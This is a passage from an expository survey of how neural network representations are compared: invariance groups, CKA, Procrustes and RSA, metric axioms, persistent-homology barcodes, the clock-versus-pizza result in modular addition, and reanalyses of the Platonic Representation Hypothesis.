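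Regularisation is another way around the theorem. One can whiten a layer partially, using a parameter α that runs from 0 (full whitening) to 1 (none). In Williams and colleagues' formulation, the square and the rectangle score 1.00 at α = 0, 0.93 at α = 0.5 and 0.89 at α = 1, where the measure becomes Procrustes. Kornblith and colleagues describe a similar family that runs from CCA to linear CKA as a penalty grows, but they add that such penalties make the meaning of "similarity" more ambiguous. SVCCA, a variant of CCA that first discards low-variance directions, has a comparable effect. *The Geometry of Updates* (2026) notes that SVCCA loses CCA's invariance, since a linear map can change which directions are discarded.

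Regularisation avoids the theorem by replacing GL(d) with a smaller group, so it does not defend GL(d). Any α above 0 makes the score depend on variances, and the measure then no longer ignores all invertible linear maps. Only the appeal to more inputs keeps GL(d), and that defence fits the ontic form of structural realism better than the epistemic one. An ontic realist can hold that the linear relations exist whether or not a sample reveals them, while an epistemic realist has to add that we know almost nothing about them below a certain number of inputs.

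Kornblith and colleagues have a second argument, which holds however many inputs are used. Networks trained from different random weights develop similar directions of large variance, and distances between inputs depend mainly on those directions. A GL(d)-invariant measure gives the same score to two networks that agree only on their directions of largest variance as to two that agree only on their directions of smallest variance. They add that training also responds to scale, since gradient descent learns fastest along the directions of largest variance. *Correcting Biased Centered Kernel Alignment Measures in Biological and Artificial Neural Networks* (2024) raises a related doubt about batch normalisation, which rescales each unit. It is an invertible linear map, yet it changes how a network behaves. These arguments give a reason to care about variances, but they don't show that O(d) is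 the right group, because a measure could respond to individual units as well as to variances.

### What a true metric requires

To say that two structures are approximately the same, we need a measure of the distance between them. Williams and colleagues require this distance to be a metric. It must be zero exactly when two representations are equivalent, be the same in both directions, and obey the triangle inequality, so that going from X to Y directly is never longer than going through a third representation Z. Without the triangle inequality, X and Y could both be close to Z but far from each other, which would make it hard to sort networks into clusters.

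Common dissimilarities violate the triangle inequality. Let Z be the square with unit 2 multiplied by 1.5, so that it lies between X and Y. With one minus linear CKA as the distance, X is 0.07 from Z and Z is 0.05 from Y, but X is 0.22 from Y. Williams and colleagues also found violations in real data. Among 1,128 pairs of regions in the mouse brain, 17 violated the inequality under one minus a regularised mean canonical correlation, and 14 did under RSA with Spearman correlation. For the first layer of a large collection of image networks, they found violations in about 10% of the pairs they sampled, using the regularised measure.

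For CKA and CCA, taking the arccosine of the similarity gives an angle, which satisfies the triangle inequality because it measures distance along the surface of a sphere. One minus the cosine can violate the inequality because it understates small distances relative to large ones. In the example, the angle is 21.0 degrees from X to Z, 17.6 degrees from Z to Y, and 38.7 degrees from X to Y, which is the sum of the first two up to rounding.

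Their general theorem covers any measure that aligns one layer with another and reports the remaining distance. The measure is a metric if the allowed alignments form a group and each one is an isometry, meaning that it preserves distances. To prove the triangle inequality, suppose that T₁ best aligns Z with X and T₂ best aligns Y with Z. Because the alignments form a group, applying T₂ and then T₁ to Y is also allowed, so the best alignment of Y with X leaves a distance no greater than the one from X to T₁T₂Y. By the ordinary triangle inequality, that distance is at most the distance from X to T₁Z plus the distance from T₁Z to T₁T₂Y. T₁ preserves distances, so the second term equals the distance from Z to T₂Y. The two terms are therefore the measured distances from X to Z and from Z to Y. Regression doesn't meet these conditions because its alignments include maps that stretch and flatten,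 and so it doesn't even treat the two layers symmetrically.

The resulting metric measures the distance between classes of equivalent matrices. This gives a structural realist a space whose points are structures and in which closeness has a consistent meaning.

The theorem leaves open which group of transformations to ignore, even though every linear isometry of Euclidean space belongs to O(d), the group of rotations and reflections. Permutations are a subgroup of O(d), so aligning units one to one also gives a metric. Whitening both layers and then rotating gives a metric that ignores every invertible linear map and translation. For convolutional layers, Williams and colleagues construct a metric that allows rotations among the filters but only shifts across the image. Realists about individual units, distances or linear relations can therefore each choose a measure that satisfies the metric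 axioms.

The metric axioms also don't determine how similar two representations are, even among measures that ignore the same transformations. The CKA angle and the Procrustes angle are both metrics, and both ignore rotations, reflections, translations and uniform scaling. An angle grows as its cosine falls, so converting cosines to angles doesn't change either measure's rankings. The two metrics still disagree about whether the stretched cube or the flattened cube is closer to the original.

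## What do topological summaries keep and discard?

Any measure built on distances depends on how much each distance counts, and CKA and Procrustes weight distances differently. For a finite sample of inputs, a topological summary also needs distances to determine which points belong together, although it seems to avoid the choice of weights by considering only pieces and holes.

### Persistent homology on four points

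Persistent homology joins points at growing distances and records the components, loops and voids that appear and vanish as the distance grows. *Topological Data Analysis for Neural Network Analysis* (Ballester, Casacuberta and Escalera, 2023) describes the most common construction, the Vietoris–Rips filtration. At a threshold t, it draws an edge between every two points at most t apart, a filled triangle on every three points that are all within t of one another, and a solid tetrahedron on every four such points. The threshold rises from 0 until every point is joined to every other.

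Each threshold gives a definite shape, and we can count its holes using algebra. A cycle is a set of edges that meets every point an even number of times, so the edges form closed loops. Some cycles bound a patch of filled triangles, while the rest go around a hole. The first Betti number, β₁, is the number of independent cycles that go around holes. β₀ is the number of separate components, and β₂ is the number of enclosed voids, such as the inside of a hollow ball.

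The square with sides of length 2, and the rectangle that results from tripling its second unit, go through these stages:

| Threshold | Square | β₀, β₁ | Rectangle | β₀, β₁ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Four points | 4, 0 | Four points | 4, 0 |
| 2 | All four sides appear | 1, 1 | The two short sides appear | 2, 0 |
| 2.83 | Diagonals appear, interior fills | 1, 0 | No change | 2, 0 |
| 6 | No change | 1, 0 | The two long sides appear | 1, 1 |
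| 6.32 | No change | 1, 0 | Diagonals appear, interior fills | 1, 0 |

At threshold 2, the sides of the square form a loop, and no triangle can fill it because each triangle needs a diagonal. At 2.83 the diagonals are included, so any three corners form a triangle, and two of these triangles fill the loop. The loop is born at 2 and dies at 2.83. In the rectangle, it is born at 6 and dies at 6.32.

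A barcode lists each feature as an interval from birth to death. The square has one loop bar, [2, 2.83), and four component bars, three of them [0, 2) and one that never ends. The rectangle has one loop bar, [6, 6.32), and four component bars: [0, 2), [0, 2), [0, 6) and one that never ends.

The bottleneck distance measures how much two barcodes differ. Each bar is paired with a bar in the other barcode or with a bar of zero length, and the distance is the largest mismatch in the pairing that keeps this largest mismatch as small as possible. Pairing the two loops with each other gives a mismatch of 4, because their births differ by that much. Pairing each loop with a bar of zero length gives a largest mismatch of only 0.41, half the length of the longer loop's bar. The bottleneck distance is therefore 0.41, and the optimal pairing treats both loops as noise, which is reasonable with only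 four points.

### What a barcode ignores

A barcode depends only on distances, so it ignores rotations, reflections and translations, as Euclidean RSA does. Uniform scaling multiplies both ends of every bar by the same factor, which a researcher can normalise away. But tripling one unit moved the loop from [2, 2.83) to [6, 6.32), and no rescaling turns one bar into the other, because the ratio of death to birth is 1.41 for the first and 1.05 for the second. The barcode is therefore not invariant under GL(2), nor under the larger group of continuous deformations. A more extreme deformation can move the four corners to the points 0, 1, 2 and 3 on a line, where no loop appears.

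The word "topological" is misleading for anyone choosing between invariance groups, because a barcode computed from distances belongs with the O(d) measures. The name is better justified when the sample is dense. If the points fill out a ring closely, a loop appears when the distance threshold reaches about the spacing between neighbours and lasts until the threshold is comparable to the width of the hole. Moderate deformations of the ring won't remove this loop, but only as long as the hole stays much wider than the gaps between points.

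A barcode discards the identity of the inputs, which the distance and kernel measures keep. If we triple unit 1 of the square instead of unit 2, we again get a 2 by 6 rectangle with the same barcode. But inputs that were 2 apart in the first rectangle are now 6 apart, and those that were 6 apart are now 2 apart. Linear CKA gives the two rectangles a score of 0.22. If the inputs are photographs, one layer might pair them by animal and another by background, and their barcodes would be identical. A realist who equates a layer's structure with its barcode has to say that the representation does not include which photograph is at which point. That is hard to accept if representing a photograph consists in relating it to other photographs.

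### Comparing two layers input by input

In 2021, Serguei Barannikov and colleagues introduced representation topology divergence (RTD), which compares two layers while keeping track of which input is which. Wang and Hu (2026), in *Symmetric Divergence and Normalized Similarity*, explain the method and try to repair it. RTD starts with a table for each layer of the distances between the same n inputs. It forms a third table by taking the smaller of the two distances for each pair of inputs, so that an edge appears in the combined shape as soon as it appears in either layer. It then records how much later each feature forms in one layer than in the combined shape, and adds up the delays.

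RTD-lite, a 2025 version that takes less computation, considers only components. The thresholds at which components merge are the edge lengths of the minimum spanning tree, the shortest set of edges that connects all the points. The square's tree has three sides, with a total length of 6. The rectangle's has two short sides and one long one, with a total length of 10. Every distance in the square is at most the corresponding distance in the rectangle, so the combined tree also has length 6. The divergence is 6 − 6 = 0 starting from the square and 10 − 6 = 4 starting from the rectangle. The usual practice is to average the two, which gives 2.

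Wang and Hu object to this asymmetry, which the average hides but does not explain. In a test with artificial clusters, the two directions of the full RTD differed by 7.7 to 13.1. Their symmetric divergence, SRTD, also forms a table of the larger distances, in which an edge appears only once both layers have it. It measures the delay between the shape where either layer has the edge and the shape where both do. For the square and the rectangle, the lite version of SRTD is 10 − 6 = 4 whichever layer comes first.

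The same test compared a single cluster of 300 points with versions that split the points into 2 to 12 clusters. SRTD rose with the number of clusters, as one would hope. RTD-lite moved in the wrong direction, and CKA hardly changed.

SRTD still has no upper limit. It grows with the number of inputs and the scale of the activations, and a few inputs with very long bars can dominate the total. Researchers often divide all distances by their 90th percentile first, which Wang and Hu call a heuristic remedy. Wang and Hu therefore propose a second measure, normalised topological similarity (NTS). It selects the pairs of inputs that form an edge in either layer's minimum spanning tree, ranks these pairs within each layer, and computes the Spearman correlation between the two rankings. NTS-E ranks the pairs by distance, and NTS-M ranks them by the threshold at which the two inputs first belong to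 the same component. The score lies between −1 and 1 and doesn't depend on scale.

For a 2-by-3 rectangle and a 2-by-6 rectangle stretched along the same unit, both versions of NTS give 1.00. For the two rectangles stretched along different units, which have identical barcodes, both give −1.00. Both are undefined for the square, because all the selected pairs are exactly 2 apart and so their distances can't be ranked.

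NTS does not measure loops or voids, and Wang and Hu acknowledge that their lightweight measures rely mainly on components. NTS-E is RSA with Spearman correlation, restricted to a small set of pairs. Two spanning trees on 5,000 inputs together contain at most 9,998 edges, under 0.1% of the 12.5 million pairs. NTS-E is topological because it uses the pairs that connect the clusters with the least total distance.

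This choice affects some comparisons between trained networks but not others. Wang and Hu trained ten copies of an eight-layer convolutional network on small photographs and compared all 45 pairs of copies, layer by layer. Neighbouring layers scored as the most alike on NTS, CKA and RSA. The lite version of SRTD gave less plausible results, in which an early layer could be closer to the last layer than a middle layer was. Both topological measures showed a sharp break at the final pooling layer, which averages over the image, but CKA did not.

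They also compared 17 language models. CKA scored most pairs outside the Llama family above 0.8, yet it rated a DeepSeek model derived from Qwen2.5-Math-7B as unlike the Qwen2.5 family. NTS-E rated them as similar. This result is less secure than the one for the convolutional networks, because they used the one layer that separated the models best and standardised the activations before applying NTS.

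### Ignoring the largest distances

A topological summary can also keep the inputs' identities by simplifying the table of distances instead of replacing it. Lin and Kriegeskorte (2024), in *The topology and geometry of neural representations*, apply the following transform to every distance d before running RSA:

- 0, if d ≤ l
- (d − l)/(u − l), if l < d < u
- 1, if d ≥ u

With l at 0 and u at the largest distance, this is ordinary RSA up to scale. As l and u approach each other, the table comes to record only which inputs are neighbours. The thresholds are quantiles and the transform operates on ranks, so layers with different scales can be compared. In the rectangle, a threshold between the length of the short sides and the next-smallest distance gives 0 to the two pairs of corners joined by short sides and 1 to the other four pairs, however tall the rectangle is.

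They argue for discarding large distances because once a brain region or a layer can tell two stimuli apart perfectly, moving their representations further apart does not help distinguish them. In a space of many dimensions, a later stage can usually use a linear boundary to split randomly placed clusters into any two groups, so the exact arrangement of distant clusters matters little. They compare the representation to a storage room, where putting two things together fixes where the second one goes, but keeping them apart leaves it almost anywhere to go. They conclude that differences among large distances may be accidents of the individual brain or training run. They add that measurement noise makes very small distances unreliable.

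They tested this by measuring how well each version of the table identifies the brain region it came from. The data came from 24 people who viewed 62 images of faces, objects and places while a scanner recorded activity in eight visual regions. For each region in a left-out person, the method picked the region whose average table across the other people was closest. The best thresholds were the 40th and 65th percentiles, which flatten most of the distances. But tables with nearby thresholds, the topology-sensitive ones, did not differ significantly from tables close to the original distances (p = 0.434). Tables that recorded only the nearest neighbours did worse than both (p = 0.005 in each case).

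The second test was to identify which layer a table came from, using ten copies of a nine-layer convolutional network trained from different random weights. Again, performance did not differ significantly between topology-sensitive and geometry-sensitive tables when the level of noise added to the distances was below 0.2. At 0.2 and above, the geometry-sensitive tables performed better.

These results don't support the idea that large distances are mostly accidental, because Lin and Kriegeskorte report that removing them did not improve identification. The results do show that the middle of the distribution is enough to tell eight regions or nine layers apart. That task is coarse, and a table can be good enough for it while losing much of what the layer does. In Lin and Kriegeskorte's own example, a brain region that represents the orientations of a striped pattern will probably arrange them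 in a circle. If the region distinguishes near-vertical and near-horizontal stripes more finely than oblique ones, the circle is uneven, and a purely topological description leaves out the unevenness.

Lin and Kriegeskorte also sampled 40 points from a figure of eight, which has two holes, and from a nearly identical curve that just fails to cross itself and so has one. The ordinary distances between points hardly differ between the two curves. The shortest paths through neighbouring points differ clearly, because the crossing opens a shortcut that affects many pairs at once. But the shortest path between two inputs depends on which other inputs are in the sample. Lin and Kriegeskorte recommend topological RSA for testing hypotheses about topology, but see no general reason for it to replace geometric RSA.

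### The clock, the pizza and the torus

The topological approach has produced a definite claim about what separate networks share on one small task, modular addition. The network receives two numbers a and b from 0 to 58 and must output the remainder when a + b is divided by 59. Networks trained on this task tend to place each number on a circle, with a at the angle θₐ = 2πfa/59 for some whole number f, the frequency. A network usually uses several frequencies, with a separate group of units for each.

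Ziqian Zhong and colleagues reported in 2023 that transformers then combine the two numbers in one of two ways. A "Clock" circuit adds the angles, which puts the pair (a, b) on the circle at θₐ + θ_b. A "Pizza" circuit adds the two points as vectors, giving (cos θₐ + cos θ_b, sin θₐ + sin θ_b). This sum has length 2|cos((θₐ − θ_b)/2)|, which depends on the difference between the numbers, so the pairs spread over a disc. Clocks were associated with transformers that learn how much attention to give each input, and Pizzas with transformers that have constant attention. A circle has the Betti numbers (β₀, β₁, β₂) = (1, 1, 0) and a disc has (1, 0, 0), so the two circuits would differ in structure even if shapes that can be continuously deformed into each other count as the same.

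Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025), in *On the Geometry and Topology of Representations*, argue that both architectures in fact learn the disc. Their argument starts from an earlier finding that each first-layer unit, before its nonlinearity, computes approximately

cos(θₐ + φ) + cos(θ_b + ψ),

where the phases φ and ψ belong to the unit. If φ = ψ in every unit, the angle-sum formula turns this into

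(cos θₐ + cos θ_b) cos φ − (sin θₐ + sin θ_b) sin φ.

When the input enters only through the two coordinates of the Pizza disc, the activations of the whole group of units have rank 2. If the phases are independent, the activations need four coordinates: cos θₐ, sin θₐ, cos θ_b and sin θ_b. These trace out a torus, the surface of a doughnut, with Betti numbers (1, 2, 1) for its one component, two loops (one for each input number) and one void. A true Clock cannot arise in either case.

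They then applied principal component analysis, which finds the directions of greatest variance, to the networks that Zhong's group had published. In both the Clock and Pizza networks, two directions accounted for over 99% of the variance in a group of units. The same held for a simple network that adds the two embedded numbers before processing them. A network that receives the two numbers concatenated needed four directions, each accounting for about 25% of the variance, as expected for a torus.

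Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues trained 703 networks (703 of each type, according to their appendix) and recorded the pair (a, b) that activated each unit most. If a unit's phases are equal, this pair lies on the diagonal a = b. The units of both transformers and the adding network clustered there, but those of the concatenating network did not. On a statistic that is zero for identical distributions, the two transformers were 0.03 apart, and each was between 0.17 and 0.20 from the concatenating network. Barcodes from 100 runs at each of three depths agreed with this grouping, indicating mostly discs in the first layer of the transformers and the adding network, and tori in that of the concatenating network.

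The two transformers are not quite the same, though. One of the measures from Zhong's group compares how the output responds to small changes in each of the two numbers. By that measure the transformers are 0.77 apart, and 0.97 and 1.27 from the adding network. In the transformers with learned attention, a few units also respond directly to a + b, as a Clock would require. There is good evidence that both first layers contain approximately the same disc, but it doesn't follow that the two designs carry out exactly the same computation.

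Topology was less informative here than the algebra. The Betti numbers (1, 0, 0) also describe a single point, a line segment and a solid ball. We need the formula to know that the direction from the centre of the disc encodes the sum. Persistent homology also misidentified the output of some networks as a disc. Whenever the researchers checked such a case by hand, they found a ring whose hole was too small for the method to detect. Barcodes were more useful in the later layers, where the theorem about phases does not apply, because they let the researchers compare hundreds of networks. But the researchers first had to group the units by frequency. An arbitrary rotation of the layer would mix these groups, so the procedure relies on individual units, although neither barcodes nor principal components do.

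In this formula, a group's activations are the disc's two coordinates multiplied by a matrix of cosines and sines of the phases. If the phases are spread evenly around the circle, this matrix stretches both coordinates equally, so two networks agree up to rotation and scaling. If the phases bunch together, the networks agree only up to an invertible linear map. A realist about distances and a realist about GL(d) could both accept the disc, and would disagree only about networks with bunched phases.

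Because adding coordinates in pairs projects the torus onto the disc, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues also make the bolder proposal that networks universally learn either one manifold or linear projections of it. This would count the concatenating network as a further instance of the same structure. But a projection from four dimensions to two has no inverse, so it belongs to none of the invariance groups. Nor is "is a projection of" an equivalence relation, since the torus determines the disc but not the reverse. A structural realist can say that the disc networks preserve part of the torus's structure, but would need a new account of sameness to say that all of these networks have the same structure.

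### Topology during training

Modular addition has an exact solution with a known shape, but no one can write down such a solution for images or language. McGuire, Jackson and colleagues (2022), in *Do Neural Networks Trained with Topological Features Learn Different Internal Representations?*, looked for signs of topology in ordinary image networks. They trained some networks on images of the digits 0, 1 and 8, which differ in their number of holes, and others only on pictures that summarise each image's barcode. CKA scores between the two types of network were low. But at some middle layers, a trained linear map with a constant shift let the later layers of a raw-image network use the output of a barcode network's early layers. The combined network was as accurate as one assembled from two barcode networks. The researchers conjecture that networks trained on raw images extract some topological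 features, though they concede that other information may have leaked into the barcode pictures.

Malhotra, Ambadkar and colleagues (2026), in *Tracking Representation Dynamics in Large Language Models with Persistent Homology*, followed four language models with 1 to 7 billion parameters through fine-tuning meant to make them helpful, harmless or both. At each checkpoint they recorded the activations at the last token of 250 prompts, and computed barcodes from samples of 160 of these activations. They measured how fast the topology changed by the Wasserstein distance between the loop barcodes of successive checkpoints. This distance is similar to the bottleneck distance but adds up the mismatches of all the bars instead of taking the largest.

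In all four models, the barcodes changed fastest early in training, as did the simpler geometric statistics (the movement of the cloud's centre, its total variance and the mean distance between points). In Gemma-3-1B, trained to be harmless, the movement of the centre and the variance had settled by about step 35, but the loop statistic remained elevated. Phi-3-mini showed the same pattern. The points were apparently still moving relative to one another, although the cloud's position and spread no longer changed.

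It is unclear how much of that rearrangement involved meaningful loops. A cloud of random Gaussian points with the same size and dimension produced about 238 loops by chance, and the Wasserstein distance responds to small shifts in the bars for all such loops. The three geometric statistics are also weak baselines, because none of them measures which inputs are near which. RSA or CKA between successive checkpoints would capture this, and if either also showed elevated change after step 35, the pairwise distances between representations would be enough to account for the result.

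## Do the measures agree when applied to trained networks?

Measures with different invariance groups disagree about how similar a square and a rectangle are. They might still agree about trained networks, which could differ from one another in fewer ways than arbitrary matrices do. When the measures disagree, researchers can tell which one is right only if they already know how the representations are related.

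### Tests with a known answer

In 2021, Frances Ding, Jean-Stanislas Denain and Jacob Steinhardt altered representations in ways that independent evidence linked to changes in what a network computes. According to Khaous and Wisniewski, they found that some measures detect such changes and others do not. Conversely, MohammadReza Davari and colleagues reported in 2023 that they could push CKA to arbitrary values without materially changing what a network computes.

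The simplest test with a known answer compares two unrelated representations. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) drew pairs of independent random matrices with 128 to 4,096 inputs and 128 to 2,048 units, for which every score should have been zero. Linear and Gaussian CKA rose as the number of units grew relative to the number of inputs, and the mean canonical correlation was highest when the two numbers were about equal. RSA stayed near zero. Mutual k-nearest neighbours, the average share of each input's k nearest neighbours that two representations have in common, also stayed low, because its chance value is only k/(n − 1) for n inputs. These two measures did best without any correction, but the test detects only false alarms, so a measure that always returned zero would pass.

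Khaous and Wisniewski tested whether measures can find a structure that is present. A language's vowels can be plotted in a plane by their first two formants, the lowest resonances of the vocal tract, which signal processing can recover from recordings without using any of the models under test. For 15 languages, they compared this arrangement of vowels with 27 representations of the same recordings. The median RSA score was 0.90 for trained speech and audio models, 0.85 for spectral features that involve no learning, 0.50 for networks with random weights and 0.33 for a model trained on images.

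RSA, linear CKA and Procrustes all ranked the trained models above the spectral features. The gap between them was 0.047 by RSA, 0.029 by CKA and 0.012 by Procrustes, but the measures have different ranges. As a share of the distance between an untrained network and a perfect score, the gaps were 9.4%, 8.7% and 6.7%, with overlapping uncertainty intervals. The next table gives the rank correlation between the orderings from each pair of measures.

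| Measures | All 27 representations | 16, without the untrained networks and the image model | The same 16, English only |
|---|---|---|---|
| RSA and CKA | 0.97 | 0.87 | 0.86 |
| RSA and Procrustes | 0.97 | 0.91 | 0.64 |
| CKA and Procrustes | 0.94 | 0.78 | 0.79 |

Much of the agreement in the first column comes from separating trained networks from untrained ones, which is easy. Among the serious candidates, CKA moved an audio codec and a model trained on music up the ranking, and a speech encoder trained on transcriptions down. No measure was best on this test. RSA had the widest range, which makes small differences easier to see, but all three measures gave the same broad ordering. The test is also narrow, since formants are one measurable property of speech and a good speech model may benefit from representing others.

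### A few directions of large variance

CKA weights directions by their variance, so a few high-variance directions can determine the score. Suppose two layers share one direction of variance 10, and each also has ten directions of variance 1 that are uncorrelated with the other layer. Half of each layer's variance then has no counterpart in the other, but linear CKA is still 10²/(10² + 10) = 0.91. Procrustes similarity is 10/(10 + 10) = 0.50, and linear regression also explains 0.50 of the variance. CCA gives one correlation of 1 and ten of 0, for a mean of 0.09.

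If two layers have a linear CKA of exactly 1, their Procrustes and regression scores are also perfect. For layers of a given width, a CKA close enough to 1 guarantees that both scores are high. But a high Procrustes or regression score doesn't guarantee a high CKA. The cube and its stretched copy have a perfect regression score but a CKA of only 0.70. If two layers share 100 directions of variance 1, and one of them has an additional direction of variance 20, their Procrustes similarity is 0.91 and their CKA is 0.45.

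How close to 1 CKA must be to guarantee a high Procrustes similarity depends on the number of directions. In the example with one shared direction, if that direction's variance is raised to 100 and each layer has 100 unshared directions instead of ten, linear CKA rises to 0.99 but Procrustes similarity is still 0.50. So no bound on Procrustes similarity that depends on CKA alone can hold for layers of every width. When CKA is well below 1, it guarantees little about the other measures, and two measures may correctly give the same pair of layers scores as different as 0.91 and 0.50, or 0.45 and 0.91. A realist then has to decide whether a layer's structure consists mainly of the few directions with the most variance or of all the directions that carry variance.

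### Confounded and symmetric inputs

Two networks can also score as alike because of the inputs we compare them on. Dujmović, Bowers and colleagues (2022), in *Obstacles to inferring mechanistic similarity using Representational Similarity Analysis*, trained a convolutional network to sort small photographs into ten classes. They then trained another network of the same design on photographs with a single altered pixel, whose position revealed the class. They chose the ten positions so that the distances between them correlated with the distances between the ten classes in the first network.

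The second network learned to rely on the pixel alone. It classified photographs perfectly with the pixel and performed near chance without it, whereas the pixel made no difference to the first network. Yet on photographs with the pixel, the RSA score between the two networks was close to that between two ordinarily trained networks. On photographs without it, the score was low. The score was also much lower for networks whose pixel positions did not match the class distances. Dujmović and colleagues obtained the same result with recordings from macaque visual cortex, where a network that relied on a small patch matched the recordings as closely as a network that had learned from natural images.

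CKA and Procrustes would have the same problem, because they also depend only on the distances between the representations of inputs. A structural realist about distances has two options. The first is to accept that the two networks have the same representational structure on these photographs, although one responds to animals and vehicles and the other to a pixel. The second is to require that the distances match on a wider range of inputs, including photographs without the pixel, on which the two networks differed. The second option seems better, but the realist then has to specify the range.

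Dujmović and colleagues draw a more critical conclusion. They say most psychologists and neuroscientists take a representation to be a relation between an internal state and something in the world, and on that view a pattern of distances cannot be the representation. They also argue that natural images contain similar confounds even when no one has altered them. Dogs and cats resemble each other in shape, colour and texture, and differ from ships in all three, so networks that use different cues could easily arrange the classes similarly.

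The opposite error, in which equivalent representations look different, can arise when the inputs have a symmetry. Pashakhanloo and Zavatone-Veth (2026), in *Stimulus symmetries can confound representational similarity analyses*, consider four units that encode a direction on a circle. The units' preferred directions are 90 degrees apart, and each unit's activation is the cosine of the angle between the input and its preferred direction, or zero if that cosine is negative. If all four preferred directions are rotated by any angle φ, a linear readout can still recover the input direction perfectly, provided its weights rotate with them.

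The four inputs at 0, 90, 180 and 270 degrees each produce an activation vector of length 1. The dot product is sin φ cos φ for neighbouring inputs and 0 for opposite ones. At φ = 0, all six pairwise distances are 1.41. At φ = 45 degrees, neighbouring inputs are only 1.00 apart while opposite ones are still 1.41 apart, so the inputs form a ring. Linear CKA between these two versions is 0.82. The two versions still differ if we treat representations related by an invertible linear map as the same, because such maps preserve linear independence, and the four activation vectors are linearly independent at φ = 0 but dependent at φ = 45 degrees.

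Pashakhanloo and Zavatone-Veth prove that the two codes perform equally well on any task that respects the symmetry. The equivalence fails for a task that treats certain directions as special, such as one where upright images matter more than tilted ones. The paper also shows that in networks trained on images, continued training can make the code drift, which changes the table of similarities. The example is awkward for a structural realist because the transformation that makes no functional difference is a rotation of the inputs. No invertible linear map of the activations reproduces this rotation, so it has no counterpart among the nested invariance groups.

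### Choices made before the measurement

Before computing any score, a researcher has to choose the inputs and decide whether to group them. Khaous and Wisniewski measured how much these choices matter for vowels. They drew 500 random subsets of the 28 English vowel categories at each of several sizes, and recomputed the gap between trained speech models and spectral features for each subset. The number of categories had no measurable effect. But two random sets of five categories gave gaps that differed by 0.146 on average, while the gap being measured was 0.055. Restricting the subsets to realistic vowel systems removed only a fifth of this spread.

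Coarser grouping also favoured weak models. After the 28 categories were merged into 12, the six weakest representations gained 0.12 and the six strongest gained 0.03. Discarding very short vowels is another common choice, and in Polish a threshold of 100 milliseconds moved the gap from −0.047 to almost zero.

These effects on the size of the gap were larger than the effect of choosing between RSA, CKA and Procrustes. Rankings of models were more robust. With 14 categories, rankings of the 16 serious candidates from two random choices of vowels correlated at 0.84, compared with 0.64 between RSA and Procrustes on English. With five categories, the correlation between two choices of vowels fell to 0.31. So the choice of measure affects the ranking more than the choice of vowels does in a rich vowel system, but less in a small one, such as that of Spanish, Mandarin or Polish.

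### The Platonic and Aristotelian hypotheses

If very different networks all arrived at the same structure, that would be the strongest reason to think it is more than an artefact of the measure or the inputs. In 2024, Huh and colleagues proposed the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, according to which networks converge on a shared statistical model of reality as they become more capable, even if their training data, objectives and kinds of input differ. They compared vision models with language models by giving the vision model an image and the language model its caption, so that each row of the two activation matrices belongs to the same image–caption pair. The two kinds of model were more similar when the language model was more capable.

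Gröger and colleagues repeated the comparison on 1,024 image–caption pairs and 204 pairings of a vision model with a language model. They argue that larger models would score higher even if their representations had no more in common.

The chance level of linear CKA rises with layer width. By the formula for unrelated random layers, linear CKA on 1,024 inputs is about 0.43 for layers of 768 units and 0.80 for layers of 4,096. Scores for trained layers are less inflated because the layers' variance is concentrated in fewer directions. *From Plato to Aristotle* (Shi, Han and colleagues, 2026) gives the exact average of linear CKA when the rows of one layer are shuffled at random. It is √(pq)/(n − 1), where n is the number of inputs and p and q are the two layers' participation ratios, which measure how many directions share the variance. If both layers spread their variance evenly over 100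 directions, the chance level on 1,024 inputs is about 0.10. The chance level of mutual nearest neighbours with k = 10 is 10/1,023, or about 0.01, at any width.

The second reason is that deeper models have more chances to get a high score. Researchers usually compare every layer of one model with every layer of the other and report the highest score. Two models with 12 layers each offer 144 comparisons and two with 40 layers offer 1,600, and the highest score tends to rise by chance as the number of comparisons grows. In the vowel study, Khaous and Wisniewski attribute 46% of the reported margin between deep models and single-layer baselines to picking the best layer.

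To correct for both effects, Gröger and colleagues shuffle the inputs of one model, applying the same shuffle to all its layers, and recompute the highest score. After several hundred shuffles, they take the 95th percentile as a threshold τ. A score s above τ becomes (s − τ)/(1 − τ), and anything lower becomes 0. They then correlated the calibrated scores with the language models' capability ranking:

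| Measure | Correlation before calibration | Correlation after calibration |
|---|---|---|
| Linear CKA | 0.86 | 0.45 |
| Gaussian CKA | 0.83 | 0.35 |
| Debiased linear CKA | 0.65 | −0.01 |
| Procrustes | 0.89 | 0.39 |
| Mutual nearest neighbours, k = 10 | 0.85 | 0.84 |
| Mutual nearest neighbours, k = 100 | 0.79 | 0.79 |

The Procrustes figures come from only 48 pairs, all involving DINOv2-family vision models. On those pairs, the RV coefficient, which equals linear CKA on centred data, fell from 0.92 to 0.31.

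Gröger and colleagues therefore propose the Aristotelian Representation Hypothesis, that networks converge on shared local neighbourhood relationships. They found that models increasingly agree on which inputs are near one another, but saw no sign of agreement on the exact distances between those neighbours. Gaussian CKA with a very narrow bandwidth, which depends on these distances, was indistinguishable from chance for most pairs of models.

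These correlations measure how similarity changes with capability, not how much structure the models share, so a correlation of 0.84 is compatible with a low overlap of neighbours. All 204 pairs were significantly more alike than chance under the global measures too. The reanalysis therefore removes most of the evidence that global similarity grows with capability, though a correlation of 0.45 is still some evidence of growth. It does not remove the evidence that global similarity exists.

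### Replies to the reanalysis

*What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, 2026) objects that the reanalysis changes two things at once. Mutual nearest neighbours is local and compares which inputs are related, while CKA is global and compares how strongly they are related. The paper therefore introduces a global measure of which inputs are related, the proportion of edges shared by the two layers' minimum spanning trees. After the same calibration, this proportion also increased with model capacity.

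They then weighted each shared neighbour or tree edge by how well the two layers agree on its length. The weight is exp(−|log a − log b|/τ), where a and b are the lengths in the two layers, each divided by the 90th percentile of that layer's distances, and τ now sets the tolerance. As τ fell, the scores dropped and the trend with capacity flattened at both scales. But a small τ heavily penalises even slight differences in length. An edge that is twice as long in one layer as in the other keeps half its weight at τ = 1, while at τ = 0.01 an edge that is only 10% longer keeps less than 0.01% of it. The result shows that the models do not share nearly exact distances, but leaves open whether they share approximate ones.

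Shi and colleagues doubt that spanning trees provide separate evidence of global structure. If no two distances are equal, a minimum spanning tree includes the edge from each input to its nearest neighbour. In the vision–language pairs they studied, these edges made up about 88% of the edges that the two trees shared. The other shared edges were more numerous than expected by chance but showed no established trend with model size.

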